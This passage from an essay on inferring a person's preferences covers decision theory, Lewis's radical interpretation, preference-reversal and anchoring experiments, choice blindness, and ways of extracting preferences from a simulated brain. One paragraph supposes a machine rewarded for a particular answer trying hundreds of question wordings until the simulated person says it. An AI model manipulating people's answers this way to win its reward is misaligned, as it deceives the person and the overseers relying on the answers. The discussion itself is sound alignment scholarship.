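| 50 per cent reading | 0.5 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 20 per cent reading | 0.2 | 25 | 2.5 | 0 | 5 |

On the 50 per cent reading, the expected values of taking the umbrella and leaving it are

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 4 = 7 \qquad 0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 8 = 4$$

and on the 20 per cent reading they are

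$$0.2 \times 25 + 0.8 \times 2.5 = 7 \qquad 0.2 \times 0 + 0.8 \times 5 = 4$$

so Ana takes the umbrella for equally good reasons on both.

The same method works for any choice she might face. Let $p(s)$ be the chance she gives to a state of the world $s$, such as rain, and let $u(a,s)$ be what action $a$ is worth to her in that state. Replace $p$ with any other probabilities $q$ that are never zero, and replace her values with

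$$u'(a,s) = u(a,s)\,\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

The new probability cancels out when we multiply it by the new value, so every expected value stays the same. In the example, the value to Ana of each outcome is multiplied by 2.5 if it happens in the rain and by 0.625 if it happens in dry weather.

The two readings can lead to opposite advice. Suppose a helper has a reliable forecast that puts the chance of rain at 20 per cent. If the 50 per cent reading is right, Ana is overestimating the chance of rain. With the correct chance, taking the umbrella is worth $0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5.2$ and leaving it is worth $0.8 \times 8 = 6.4$, so the helper should tell her to leave it at home. If the 20 per cent reading is right, she already has the correct chance, and he should let her take it. Both readings would lead to the same advice if he knew for certain whether it would rain, but helpers rarely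 have that certainty.

### What representation theorems assume

Decision theorists have proved *representation theorems*, which seem to rule out this kind of trade-off. Such a theorem assumes that a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, for example that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. It then proves that she chooses as if she were maximising expected value, given some set of probabilities and values. In the best-known version, which the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, her preferences fit only one set of probabilities, and only one set of values apart from the choice of zero and unit.

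Savage's theorem excludes the 20 per cent reading by assuming that an outcome has the same value whatever the state of the world. Economists call this state-independent utility. The umbrella alone doesn't violate it, since keeping dry in a downpour and carrying an umbrella around in the sun are different outcomes. So suppose someone offers Ana a choice between a bar of chocolate if it rains and the same chocolate if it stays dry, and she doesn't mind which she gets. If chocolate is always worth 5 to her, she must think that rain and dry weather are equally likely. The 20 per cent reading can explain her indifference only by making the chocolate worth 12.5 in the rain and 3.125 in dry weather:

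$$0.2 \times 12.5 = 0.8 \times 3.125 = 2.5$$

If its value can't depend on the weather, only the 50 per cent reading remains.

Ana's choices cannot justify this assumption, because both readings predict the same choices. Whether those choices satisfy Savage's axioms does not depend on the reading either. The assumption is also sometimes false, since many people want soup more on a wet day. An investigator with a simulation could also compare how the copy's brain responds to chocolate in wet and dry weather. Equal responses would be some evidence for the 50 per cent reading, but only if he already accepted that they measure how much Ana values the chocolate.

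Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, argue that representation theorems can't do what an interpreter needs. Their interpreter has the same task as Lewis's, but the person being interpreted is a woman called Karla. They assume that she often believes one thing more strongly than another, so if a method can't determine which she believes more strongly, it misses a fact about her.

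Savage's theorem requires Karla to have preferences about *constant acts*, which lead to the same outcome whatever happens. Even a weaker version of the theorem needs two of them. If Karla thinks a meteorite might soon kill everyone, each must lead to exactly the same outcome whether the meteorite strikes or humanity lasts another 200,000 years. Nobody could offer her such a choice, and she may have no preference about it. It is also implausible that people need such preferences to have any beliefs or desires at all.

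Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which both Lewis and Davidson discussed, has less demanding axioms. But under it, Karla's preferences determine only the products of probabilities and values, as in the umbrella example, and not the probabilities and values separately. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson show that this would also affect Davidson's method of interpreting her language. He wanted to choose the translation under which as many as possible of the sentences she accepts are true. If her choices fit a probability of either 0.6 or 0.4 for a sentence, it may be unclear whether she accepts it, and so which translation is best.

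Other decision theorists have added to Jeffrey's theory to get a single set of probabilities. James Joyce adds facts about which things a person believes more strongly than others, but these are among the facts the interpreter is trying to discover. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditional statements. For example, Karla might rather learn that "if dinner is chicken, there will be white wine" is true than that "if dinner is beef, there will be beer" is true. An interpreter can offer her chicken with wine or beef with beer, but no choice of dinner would reveal which conditional she would rather learn is true.

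### Elliott's defence of Lewis

Elliott (2023) replies in *Radical Misinterpretation* that these objections don't apply to Lewis, who never claimed that preferences alone determine beliefs and desires. Lewis thought that ordinary psychology resembles decision theory, but he didn't require anyone to satisfy the axioms of a representation theorem. Those axioms are often much stronger than decision theory itself requires, because they are meant to guarantee a unique answer.

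Applying the theorems usually involves assuming that a person's preferences show in what she would choose if she had fewer options. Elliott gives an example in which this assumption fails. Karl is cycling along a path when he sees another cyclist coming towards him in his lane. He would most like to change lanes, then to carry on and let the other cyclist go round him, and least like to stop. To check that he prefers carrying on to stopping, one might ask what he would do if he couldn't change lanes. But if Karl found that he couldn't, he might suppose that the other cyclist couldn't either, and stop. An investigator who removes an option from a simulation may likewise change what the copy believes.

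Lewis's theory instead takes into account how people would behave after any course of experience. On Elliott's reading, Karl counts as afraid of clowns partly because seeing a red nose and silly shoes would make him run, even if he never sees a clown.

Even a complete record of such dispositions, which a simulation could provide, doesn't settle which reading of the umbrella case is right. Suppose Ana's copy sees a clear sky, which is four times as common on mornings that stay dry as on mornings that turn wet. On the 50 per cent reading, her estimate of the chance of rain falls to 20 per cent. Taking the umbrella is now worth 5.2 to her and leaving it 6.4, so she leaves it. On the 20 per cent reading, her estimate falls to about 6 per cent. Taking the umbrella is worth about 3.8 and leaving it about 4.7, so she leaves it again. If she updates her beliefs by the usual rules of probability,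 both readings will give the same choice after any evidence.

Elliott accepts that rules about causes and effects will leave several interpretations possible. So did Lewis, who added presumptions about which beliefs and desires are reasonable. He thought, for instance, that a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible. These presumptions can help with the umbrella example. If it has rained on half of the mornings that Ana remembers as being like this one, she can reasonably believe that the chance of rain is 50 per cent. To defend the 20 per cent reading, an interpreter would have to say that she started with a strange bias against expecting rain.

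So Elliott successfully defends Lewis against the charge that he relies on theorems that can't support his view, but much then depends on the presumptions, which Lewis only sketched. Lewis conjectured that at most one interpretation could satisfy all of his rules perfectly. He gave no proof, and said that if several did, this would only show that he hadn't found all the rules. This reply is reasonable if further rules turn up, but it makes his view hard to test.

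Elliott also compares the presumptions to the choice of a zero and a unit for measuring temperature. This understates their effect, because switching from Fahrenheit to Centigrade doesn't change what anyone should do about the heating. Switching from the 50 per cent reading to the 20 per cent reading affects whether a well-informed helper tells Ana to leave her umbrella at home.

### The alien observer

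Armstrong's alien shows how an observer can apply such presumptions charitably and still go wrong. She takes emotional public speech as sincere and calm private speech as insincere, partly because her own species behaves similarly. When she finds people writing calmly about how authentic strong emotion is, she decides that a little truth sometimes slips out even when people are insincere.

People who want to correct the alien could try making passionate speeches in public. But other people will be shouting the opposite, and anyone who has calmly decided to make a passionate speech is likely to sound forced. She notices this and adds to her theory the rule that emotional speeches expressing calm opinions are insincere. The rule is more or less true, but it makes her misunderstanding worse.

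A commenter suggested that the alien could test her theory on facts that people have a reason to lie about. She could find out who broke a vase, then compare what the culprit says about it calmly in private with what he says during a public row. If the private confessions were true and the public denials were false, that would count against her theory. But when someone states a preference, she has no independent fact to check it against. She would have to make the plausible assumption that people are honest about their preferences in the same situations as they are honest about vases. Someone replied to the commenter that psychologists who design such tests start with roughly the same theory of mind as the people they study.

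The alien is also partly right about us. Another commenter said that people sometimes use strong emotion to express things they would otherwise hold back, and that the commenter's own calm private speech was no closer to their values. Armstrong himself called the contrast between the two kinds of speech a rough approximation.

### Whose standard of charity applies

The alien could defend herself by citing the crude form of Lewis's Principle of Charity, under which interpreters should ascribe beliefs and desires like their own. Interpreting humans by the standards of her own species is a natural way to do that. Elliott takes Lewis's "we" to mean human beings, and thinks Lewis would have allowed Martians to have different basic desires. An alien interpreting a human should therefore ask what a human would probably want. This is better advice, but she can follow it only if she already knows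 a good deal about what humans want.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that human interpreters with different desires, beliefs and evidence would undoubtedly interpret Karla differently too, even if they were all charitable. For example, someone who is in bed by ten every night may think it obvious that Ana wants to sleep, while someone who loves the series may think she wants to watch it and feels guilty about having fun.

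A cautious answer is to treat a preference as settled only if every reasonable human standard supports it. Ana would then definitely prefer drinking her tea to spilling it in her lap, and no reasonable standard would support the view that she wants the opposite of everything she pursues. But it might be indeterminate whether she prefers the episode or the sleep. Lewis was willing to accept this sort of result. He thought some people's desires really are confused, and gave the example of a compulsive thief. On his view, an interpreter who finds no single answer about such a person may be describing them correctly.

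An interpreter will find no single answer if Ana's preference is indeterminate, but also if the rules of interpretation aren't good enough. To show that her preference is indeterminate, we would have to show that better rules wouldn't decide it.

### What kind of premise is being added

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing premises normative, and compare the gap between behaviour and preferences to Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". They also describe these premises in terms of probability. The chance that someone with reward function $R$ would follow policy $\pi$ is

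$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

where $P(p)$ is the chance that the person has planner $p$, which the observer has to decide without help from behaviour.

The best argument for calling this decision normative is that a planner determines which of Ana's actions are mistakes, and calling an action a mistake is evaluating it. Two people could agree about every neuron in her copy and still disagree about whether staying up was a mistake. They would probably argue about what matters in life.

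However, "Ana prefers sleep" is not a claim about what ought to happen. Someone could accept it and still think that she ought to finish the series, or that nobody ought to interfere. Concluding that a machine should help her get to bed requires the further premise that it should give people what they prefer. The comparison with Hume correctly implies that the evidence can't establish what Ana prefers without an added premise, but it doesn't show that this premise is an "ought".

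Lewis treated the premise as part of the concept of desire. He compared our knowledge of the rules to our knowledge of grammar, which we follow without being able to state it. According to Elliott, Lewis thought it was enough that people could recognise the rules, once explained, as something they had believed all along. This explains why people don't need lessons in interpreting one another. It also explains why saying that Ana wants the opposite of everything she pursues sounds like a misuse of "wants", and not just a harsh judgment.

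The concept is less demanding than decision theory. Elliott stresses that, for Lewis, ordinary psychology credits people with only a "modicum of rationality", and that an interpretation can portray someone as too rational.

Lewis also thought the concept was vague about strange cases, and saw little point in making it precise for situations that will hardly ever arise. That is a good reason to leave it vague about brains in bottles, but not about Ana's case, because people often stay up too late and regret it.

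The third view is that the premise is an empirical claim about human psychology. Perhaps an interpreter shouldn't be expected to work out one person's preferences without knowing what people are like, just as nobody expects a physicist to work out the laws of nature from one falling stone with no background knowledge. Psychologists have learned a great deal about what people are like by observation. They discovered many biases only recently, which suggests that an ordinary understanding of desire didn't include them. If interpretation depends on facts like these, an observer could learn them from other people, the way it learns any other fact.

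Experiments alone don't show whether behaviour is mistaken. For example, researchers can observe that people's bids for chocolate depend on the last digits of their social security numbers. They conclude that the digits distort the bids without changing how much the chocolate is worth to people. This is surely right, but they reach it by assuming that an arbitrary number doesn't affect how much someone wants chocolate.

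Quine would have rejected the choice between the second and third views. He argued that nobody can define, without going in a circle, the difference between statements true because of what words mean and statements true because of how the world is. If so, there may be no sharp answer to whether "people usually pursue what they want" is a definition or a very well-supported theory. Either way, an observer who doesn't already accept that statement needs to get it from somewhere.

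It seems better to classify the assumptions one at a time. The assumption that desires tend to lead people towards what they desire seems to be part of the concept of desire, and it is enough to rule out the reversed reading of Ana. Facts about how much people typically mind getting wet, or how tiredness affects their choices, are empirical, although psychologists need the concept of desire to describe their findings.

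Neither the concept of preference nor psychology seems to determine whether Ana's choice to keep watching television at eleven or her regret in the morning shows what she prefers. Someone who only wants to forecast television audiences can use her choice without judging how she ought to be treated. But a helper who plans to switch off the television for her needs a reason to put her regret ahead of her choice, and that reason has to be at least partly normative.

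## Whether there are stable preferences to find

Many psychologists think people often construct their preferences when asked, from whatever comes to mind, including the wording of the question. If Ana constructs her preference for sleep this way, an investigator who searches her copy will find the process that produces her answers but no stored ranking behind them.

A preference can be definite even if the person works it out only when asked. A navigation app doesn't store the shortest route between every two addresses, but it gives the same route whenever someone asks. So if people construct their preferences when asked, that is a problem for the investigator mainly if different ways of asking for the same comparison produce different answers.

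### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets that paid about the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. About an hour later, the students imagined that they owned each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

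Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask a higher price for it. But 127 of the students (73 per cent) asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. On average, they rated their preference as just as strong in these pairs as in the pairs where their choices and prices agreed, so they weren't simply indifferent.

Perhaps each student had one true preference and sometimes misreported it. To test this, Lichtenstein and Slovic supposed that the safe bet is truly preferred with probability $p$, and that people make random mistakes at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let $a$ be the share of cases in which someone chose the safe bet and also priced it higher, and $d$ the share in which someone did both for the long shot. Let $b$ be the share in which someone chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher, and $c$ the share with the opposite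 reversal. The model then implies

$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad - bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)}$$

The students' answers gave $a = 0.085$, $b = 0.425$, $c = 0.031$ and $d = 0.459$, which makes the right-hand side about 0.29. But $p(1-p)$ is never more than 0.25, so no value of $p$ fits. At $p = 0.5$, which comes closest, the model predicts that the two kinds of reversal will be equally common, but one was almost 14 times as common as the other.

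The model does assume that mistakes are equally likely whichever bet someone prefers. Someone who believes in stored preferences could say that people's choices match their stored ranking and that they overprice long shots. Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the prices in a similar way. They think people pricing a bet start with the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough, whereas people choosing between bets have no such starting point. But it isn't obvious that the choices are more accurate. In a second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, the size of the possible losses affected people's choices but not their prices, and the size of the prizes affected their prices but not their choices.

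The effect has held up well. In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money and made each decision three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. Eleven still reversed at least once. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, later found the same pattern among customers of a Las Vegas casino.

The experimenter also tried to talk the 11 students out of their reversals. Suppose a student prices the long shot at 7 points and the safe bet at 4, but would rather play the safe bet. The experimenter can sell him the long shot for 7, swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for 4. The student loses 3 points without playing either bet, and the experimenter can repeat the trades. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did after hearing about this *money pump*. The other two refused, insisting that their original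 answers showed their true feelings.

### Prices that follow an arbitrary number

Armstrong and Mindermann's example of an intricate bias, the experiment on prices and social security numbers, comes from *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students said whether they would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. They had a real chance of having to buy something at these prices. The 20% of students with the highest digits offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and the 20% with the lowest offered $16.

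However, more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better of two wines above the ordinary one. Their ranking of similar goods was stable even though the prices they would pay weren't. But putting a price on a product also means ranking it against money. Given a choice between the keyboard and $30, a typical student with low digits would have taken the money, while a typical student with high digits would have taken the keyboard.

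Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. They settle on a largely arbitrary price within that range, then try to keep their later answers consistent with it. A student who has agreed to pay $25 for an ordinary wine will pay at least that for a rare one. Her choices then look as orderly as if she had always known what wine was worth to her.

Ignorance of the products can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, 132 people listened to an unpleasant noise for 30 seconds and then said how much they would need to be paid to hear more of it. People who had first considered hearing it again for 10 cents wanted about 40 cents on average, and people who had considered 50 cents wanted about 60.

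These results have replicated less reliably than preference reversals. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) gave random numbers to students in a laboratory and asked for their selling prices for six goods. Among the 79 students whose data they analysed, the correlation between number and price ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original experiment. They found similarly weak effects for buying prices, and none for lotteries. They had replaced some of the goods and moved the experiment out of the classroom, and they accept that such changes might explain the difference. But if small changes can weaken the effect this much, it is poor evidence that prices are arbitrary in general.

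The statistics blog Data Colada defends the original experiments. Its analysis of their results suggests that selective reporting is unlikely to explain them, and one of its writers repeats the study with his own students every year. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a review of 2,601 measured effects, finds that overall, numbers people have just considered greatly influence their judgments. But the influence is smaller or absent when the number is random or people have money at stake, and both were true of the students with the keyboard.

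### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In three of the 15 rounds, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. According to *This is the person you selected* (2014), the participants failed to notice 308 of 354 switches, or 87 per cent. Many explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

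Later experimenters have also found low rates of immediate detection, but the rate depends on the task and on what counts as noticing. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 32 people in Singapore objected to only 16.9 per cent of switches at the time, but three quarters had mentioned a switch by the time the researchers finished asking whether there had been any problems. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports that people detected 40.5 per cent of changes to their own ratings.

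Some participants may have noticed the switch and said nothing, because they were polite or didn't much care. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) measured the pupils of people choosing between pictures on a screen. Their pupils widened after switches, as pupils do when people are surprised, whether or not they reported the switch. This suggests that something in the brain often keeps track of the original choice while the person defends the other one. The paper calls the result conclusive evidence that people detect switches without saying so. That seems too strong, because some of the comparisons involved very few people, and a brain can register a surprise that the person isn't aware of.

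People can also miss a switch without losing their original preference. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, 62 per cent of the responses from people who missed a switch were consistent with their original preferences, and 20 per cent implied a significant change. So these experiments are better evidence that people invent reasons for their choices than that they have no preferences.

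When Ana's copy tells an investigator why it wanted the episode, its explanation could therefore be as invented as the reasons people gave for the wrong photograph. He could check by switching the copy's choice and tracing the activity in its simulated brain from its eyes to its answer.

### The claim that the mind is flat

In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), the psychologist Nick Chater goes much further. Blackmore and Troscianko (2018), in *Out with folk psychology, in with what?*, summarise him as claiming that people struggle to plumb their mental depths because there are none. Collins, in *Nick Chater’s The Mind is Flat*, quotes Chater as writing that nobody "has ever been guided by inner beliefs or desires". On this view, Ana's brain improvises her motives from moment to moment, and there are no hidden motives for the investigator to find.

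The neuroscientist Tristan Bekinschtein disagrees. In his review of *The Mind Is Flat*, he argues that brain networks outside our awareness handle most of perception, in parallel, and constantly feed into the slower stream of conscious thought. He believes that his memories form his desires and that unconscious biases make him who he is. If he is right, Ana's answers could be improvised even though the memories and biases that shape them last for years.

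The experiments themselves point to lasting influences of this kind. The students reversed their preferences between bets in a predictable direction, and nearly all of them ranked the better wine higher whatever their digits were. Researchers have also predicted people's later choices from recordings of their brains made while they weren't choosing anything. Something fairly stable must produce these patterns. Chater could agree but deny that it should be called a "desire", in which case the dispute is partly about the word. If something in Ana's brain has pulled her towards the next episode on two hundred nights, the investigator will want to know about it, whatever it is called.

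Chater's claim is more convincing about the motives people report. Ana may have come up with her explanation after she pressed play, so a search for the hidden wish it describes may well find nothing.

### Asking the same question a thousand times

Ariely and colleagues had to compare different students, because someone who has named a price for a keyboard tends to keep the next price consistent with the first. An investigator with Ana's copy can reset it after each answer. Suppose he saves the copy's state at eleven o'clock and, starting from that state each time, asks it a thousand times whether it would rather go to bed or watch the episode. He varies the wording, the order of the options, a random number on the screen, and whether the next episode is set to start by itself. Unless the simulation includes random noise, any variation in the answers comes from these changes.

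If the copy chooses sleep 970 times out of a thousand, that is evidence that she prefers sleep at that moment, even if her brain stores no such ranking. If it chooses sleep 500 times, she may be indifferent, or she may have an *incomplete* preference, meaning that she doesn't rank the two options. To tell these apart, he can add a pound to the offer of sleep. If she was indifferent, the copy should now choose sleep nearly every time. If the pound changes only ten answers, her preference looks incomplete. She prefers sleep and a pound to sleep alone, but she ranks neither against the episode.

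The copy's answers would not be evidence of any preference if they didn't depend on what the options were. For example, the copy might always pick the first option, even if that was spilling hot tea in its lap. It is hard to believe that anyone would choose this way about everything.

The result of counting answers depends on how often the investigator uses each framing. Ana will probably choose the next episode more often if it starts by itself in 900 of the thousand runs than if it does so in 100. One could avoid this by saying that she prefers sleep only if she chooses it under every framing, but this rule leaves some options unranked. Suppose her price for a keyboard ranges from $16 to $56 depending on the number she sees first. By this rule, she prefers the keyboard to $10 and prefers $60 to the keyboard, but has no preference between the keyboard and $30. Similarly, someone who chooses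 the safe bet but puts a higher price on the long shot has no preference between them.

But it does depend on which framings he allows. If he includes a version in which someone shouts at her to keep watching, a single answer could rule out a preference that the other 999 support. And if he tells the copy that missing sleep is damaging its heart, he has changed the options, or at least what it knows about them. He has to decide which differences between questions should matter, and he can't settle this from the copy's answers, because they may change whether or not a difference should matter.

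Ana's regret is a different problem. At eleven o'clock, the copy might choose the episode under 900 of the framings, then say the next morning under 970 of them that it would rather have slept. Both answers would be fairly stable, but they would conflict. Testing more framings won't resolve that conflict, though letting the copy reflect might.

### A brain that votes

A person could also give the same answer under every framing and still have no overall ranking. Imagine that Ana's brain has three parts, each with a fixed ranking of sleep, the episode and a book:

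- sleep, then the episode, then the book
- the episode, then the book, then sleep
- the book, then sleep, then the episode

She takes an option if at least two parts rank it above all the others on offer. Otherwise she picks at random. Two parts rank sleep above the episode, two rank the episode above the book, and two rank the book above sleep. When she is offered any two options, she makes the same choice every time, but her choices form a cycle. When she is offered all three, she picks each about a third of the time, because no two parts have the same favourite.

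A learning method that assumes a single reward function with random errors would wrongly conclude that she is indifferent among the three options, even though she never hesitates between any two of them. Her choices form a circle in which each option beats one of the others and loses to the other, so the best fit gives all three equal rewards.

An investigator who knew that she worked by majority vote could recover all three rankings from her choices between pairs, because no other combination of three strict rankings produces this circle. He would find more stable preferences inside her than her behaviour as a whole shows, but none of them would clearly be *hers*. He could still rely on anything the parts agree about. If they all rank lying awake below everything else, he shouldn't keep her awake in bed when he could let her sleep.

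The three-voter example is a simplification, but it shows that the investigator could know every ranking in a brain, and exactly how the brain combines them, and there might still be no single ranking that belongs to the person.

### Whether there is a rational agent inside

Economists have had a similar argument about policy. Traditional economists assume that people have stable preferences that don't depend on context, and judge policies by how well they satisfy those preferences. When experiments suggested that preferences do change with context, many behavioural economists treated the inconsistencies as mistakes. They tried to work out what people would have preferred if they had reasoned correctly, a method critics call *preference purification*.

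Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this method implicitly divides a person into an inner rational agent and a layer of psychology that interferes with it. They see no psychological basis for assuming such an agent exists, and little evidence about what it would prefer.

Suppose Ana chooses cake or fruit at a cafeteria counter according to which is at the front. She knows how both taste and how they affect her health, and she reasons correctly. Someone trying to purify her preference by removing mistakes would find none, unless he counted the display's influence as a mistake. But that would assume her true preference is independent of context, which the experiments called into question.

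Planner-reward pairs divide a person in much the same way. If Infante and colleagues are right, some people may have no correct pair, so even a perfect copy of their brains would not reveal one.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman objected to parts of this critique. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) replied in *On the Econ within*, acknowledging that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they were attacking. (An "Econ" is the perfectly rational person of economics textbooks.) *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers the purifiers another defence by distinguishing procedural rationality (roughly, how a person reasons) from structural rationality (roughly, whether their attitudes fit together). If purifying a person's preferences just means making them coherent, it doesn't require a rational agent inside the person.

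This answers the charge of bad psychology, but there is usually more than one way to make preferences coherent. A student who chose the safe bet and priced the long shot higher can change either the choice or the price. In the voting example, reversing any one of Ana's three choices between pairs breaks the circle, and each reversal gives her a different favourite. Whoever purifies her preferences therefore needs a reason to keep some of her answers and discard others.

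Nine of the 11 students who reversed their preferences between bets changed at least one answer when the experimenter explained the inconsistency, which is some evidence that they saw it as a mistake. But the experimenter pressed harder on those who resisted, so some may have changed their answers just to end the interview. An investigator with a copy of a student could repeat the interview, sometimes pushing towards the safe bet and sometimes towards the long shot. If the copy ended up preferring the safe bet either way, the purifiers would have a good case. If it preferred whichever bet the investigator pushed, the interview would have created the preference.

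*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents the difficulty as an impossibility result, and classifies economists by which of two principles they use to infer welfare from behaviour. One is consumer sovereignty, roughly that a person's own choices determine what is good for them. The other is that what is good for them doesn't depend on context. The two are easy to combine for someone who always chooses the same thing. But if Ana takes cake when cake is at the front and fruit when fruit is at the front, anyone who wants a single answer about which is better for her has to overrule one of her choices.

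Infante and colleagues prefer policies that make it easier for people to choose over policies that satisfy purified preferences. A helper who took this advice could stop asking what Ana wants deep down and let her do as she likes at eleven o'clock. But he would still have to decide whether the next episode should play automatically, and his decision may determine what she does.

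## Ways to extract preferences from a simulation

A helper deciding whether Ana's next episode should play automatically could ask her simulated copy. He could also give the copy a month to think before it answers, or calculate what it wants from the program that runs it, without asking it anything. Each method needs a further assumption to infer Ana's preferences from the copy, and each goes wrong in a different way.

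### Asking the copy

The helper gives the copy a quiet simulated room and a voice to talk to. He asks whether it would rather sleep or watch the episode, asks again in different words, and takes the answer as Ana's preference.

Her policy already includes what she would say to any question, so her answers add nothing to it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem therefore applies to what she says as much as to what she eats, and an investigator who thinks she wants the episode can attribute her answer to politeness. Christiano examined an approach in which a machine can ask its user clarifying questions, and he still thought it would need a model of the user's mistakes.

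The added assumption is that people who have no reason to mislead anyone usually describe their own preferences correctly. This is weaker than the premise of the self-knowledge argument, which treated Ana's belief about herself as knowledge, and there are good reasons to accept it. A question can single out the comparison that matters, whereas what Ana does with the remote control also depends on the cliff-hanger, the cold bedroom and the effort of standing up. She can answer questions about choices she has never faced. She can also reject the question. If the copy says it doesn't much care about sleep or television and wishes its sister would ring, the helper has learned something he wouldn't have thought to test. He can also check for some kinds of dishonesty by asking once when the copy believes nobody is listening and again, from the same starting point, when it believes its mother is.

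The main objection is that the copy may make up its answer on the spot, as people did when they defended photographs they had turned down. The way he asks can also produce the answer. Suppose the copy says "sleep" under 99 wordings out of a hundred. A machine that earns a reward whenever the copy says "episode" could try 300 wordings at random, and its chance of finding at least one that works would be

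$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

So the helper should decide how to word his questions before he hears any answers, and he shouldn't let anything that benefits from the answer choose the wording.

Even an honest and stable answer can be the wrong thing to act on. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives the example of a friend who asks you to fetch orange juice from the refrigerator. You find only lemonade and bring that, because you think your friend would want it if they knew there was no orange juice. Ana's answer also depends on what she knows, and she may not know how tired she will be tomorrow or that the next episode is dull.

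### Letting the copy reflect

The helper could therefore let the copy sleep well and give it the relevant facts and plenty of time before asking, then adopt whatever verdict it reaches. This is a form of *indirect normativity*, which the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes as specifying a machine's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions.

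Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, turned the idea into a precise definition of a goal. In outline, it works like this:

1. Take an exact mathematical model of one person's brain.
2. Describe what would happen if that brain were in a simple virtual world, with an enormously powerful computer and as much time as it liked.
3. Let $U$ be the utility function that the person would eventually write down.
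4. Tell the machine to maximise $U$.

A machine might be able to estimate the verdict a person would reach after idealised reflection without running the reflection. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this verdict, $U$, to the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$, which is easy to define but very hard to compute exactly. Mathematicians can still estimate it, since roughly one number in $9 \times 10^{29}$ in that range is prime. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano writes $U(w)$ for how good he would judge a world $w$ to be after such reflection, so a machine unsure of that judgment could choose the action with the highest expected $U(w)$. However, the estimate for primes relies on a theorem, and no comparable theorem predicts what Ana would think after a thousand years.

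*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that any mathematical model of a brain will be partly wrong. A perfect simulation removes that difficulty and makes the first step trivial. The remaining question is whether the verdict should count as Ana's preference. Christiano claimed only that his definition was, as far as he knew, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He didn't think it was an adequate way to control a powerful machine.

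Philosophers had already proposed similar definitions of what is good for a person, called *full-information theories*. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of her would want her actual self to want. Lewis, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), held that something is a value if we would desire to desire it after imagining it as fully as possible.

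The difference between Brandt's test and Railton's matters when Ana wants to watch the next episode of a series. In Brandt's test, a copy with all the relevant information knows how the series ends, so it may not want to see the episode. That doesn't show that Ana's wish to see it is a mistake. In Railton's, the helper asks the informed copy what it wants for an Ana who doesn't know the ending, and the copy might well want her to enjoy finding out.

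Using these theories to find Ana's preferences also requires assuming that what she would want under improved conditions is what she really prefers now. In one sense this is clearly false, because the friend who asked for orange juice did want orange juice. The assumption is more plausible for the goals behind a request. The friend wanted something cold to drink, and the facts about the refrigerator only changed the best way to get it. But if a month of reflection changes what the copy wants as an end in itself, the helper may have found a new preference rather than one Ana already had.

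David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single informed self could fairly compare all the lives a person might lead. She might have to live a life to know what it is like, and what some lives are like depends on not knowing the alternatives. Someone who has already lived as a celebrity can't find out what village life is like for a person who has never left the village. Erasing her memories between lives would help, but she would eventually have to remember all the lives at once to compare them.

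Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that someone who had taken in so much information might have a different personality and different concerns, so it isn't clear why her verdict should have authority over the original person. This is a strong objection to letting a copy that has spent ten thousand years with a supercomputer decide what Ana prefers, but a much weaker one if the copy has only had a quiet evening to think. The helper could ask Ana how much reflection she would trust, but he would then be relying on her unreflective answer to decide how much reflection to give the copy.

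### When the order of information changes the verdict

Two copies can also learn the same facts and end up with opposite preferences. Let $s$ measure how strongly a copy leans towards sleep, from 0 to 1. The copy prefers sleep if $s$ is above one half and the episode if $s$ is below. Suppose $s$ starts at one half. Suppose also that a vivid account of what waking up rested is like moves $s$ halfway from its current value to 1, and a vivid account of what these evenings with the series mean to Ana moves it halfway from its current value to 0.

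$$\text{sleep first: } 0.5 \to 0.75 \to 0.375$$

$$\text{series first: } 0.5 \to 0.25 \to 0.625$$

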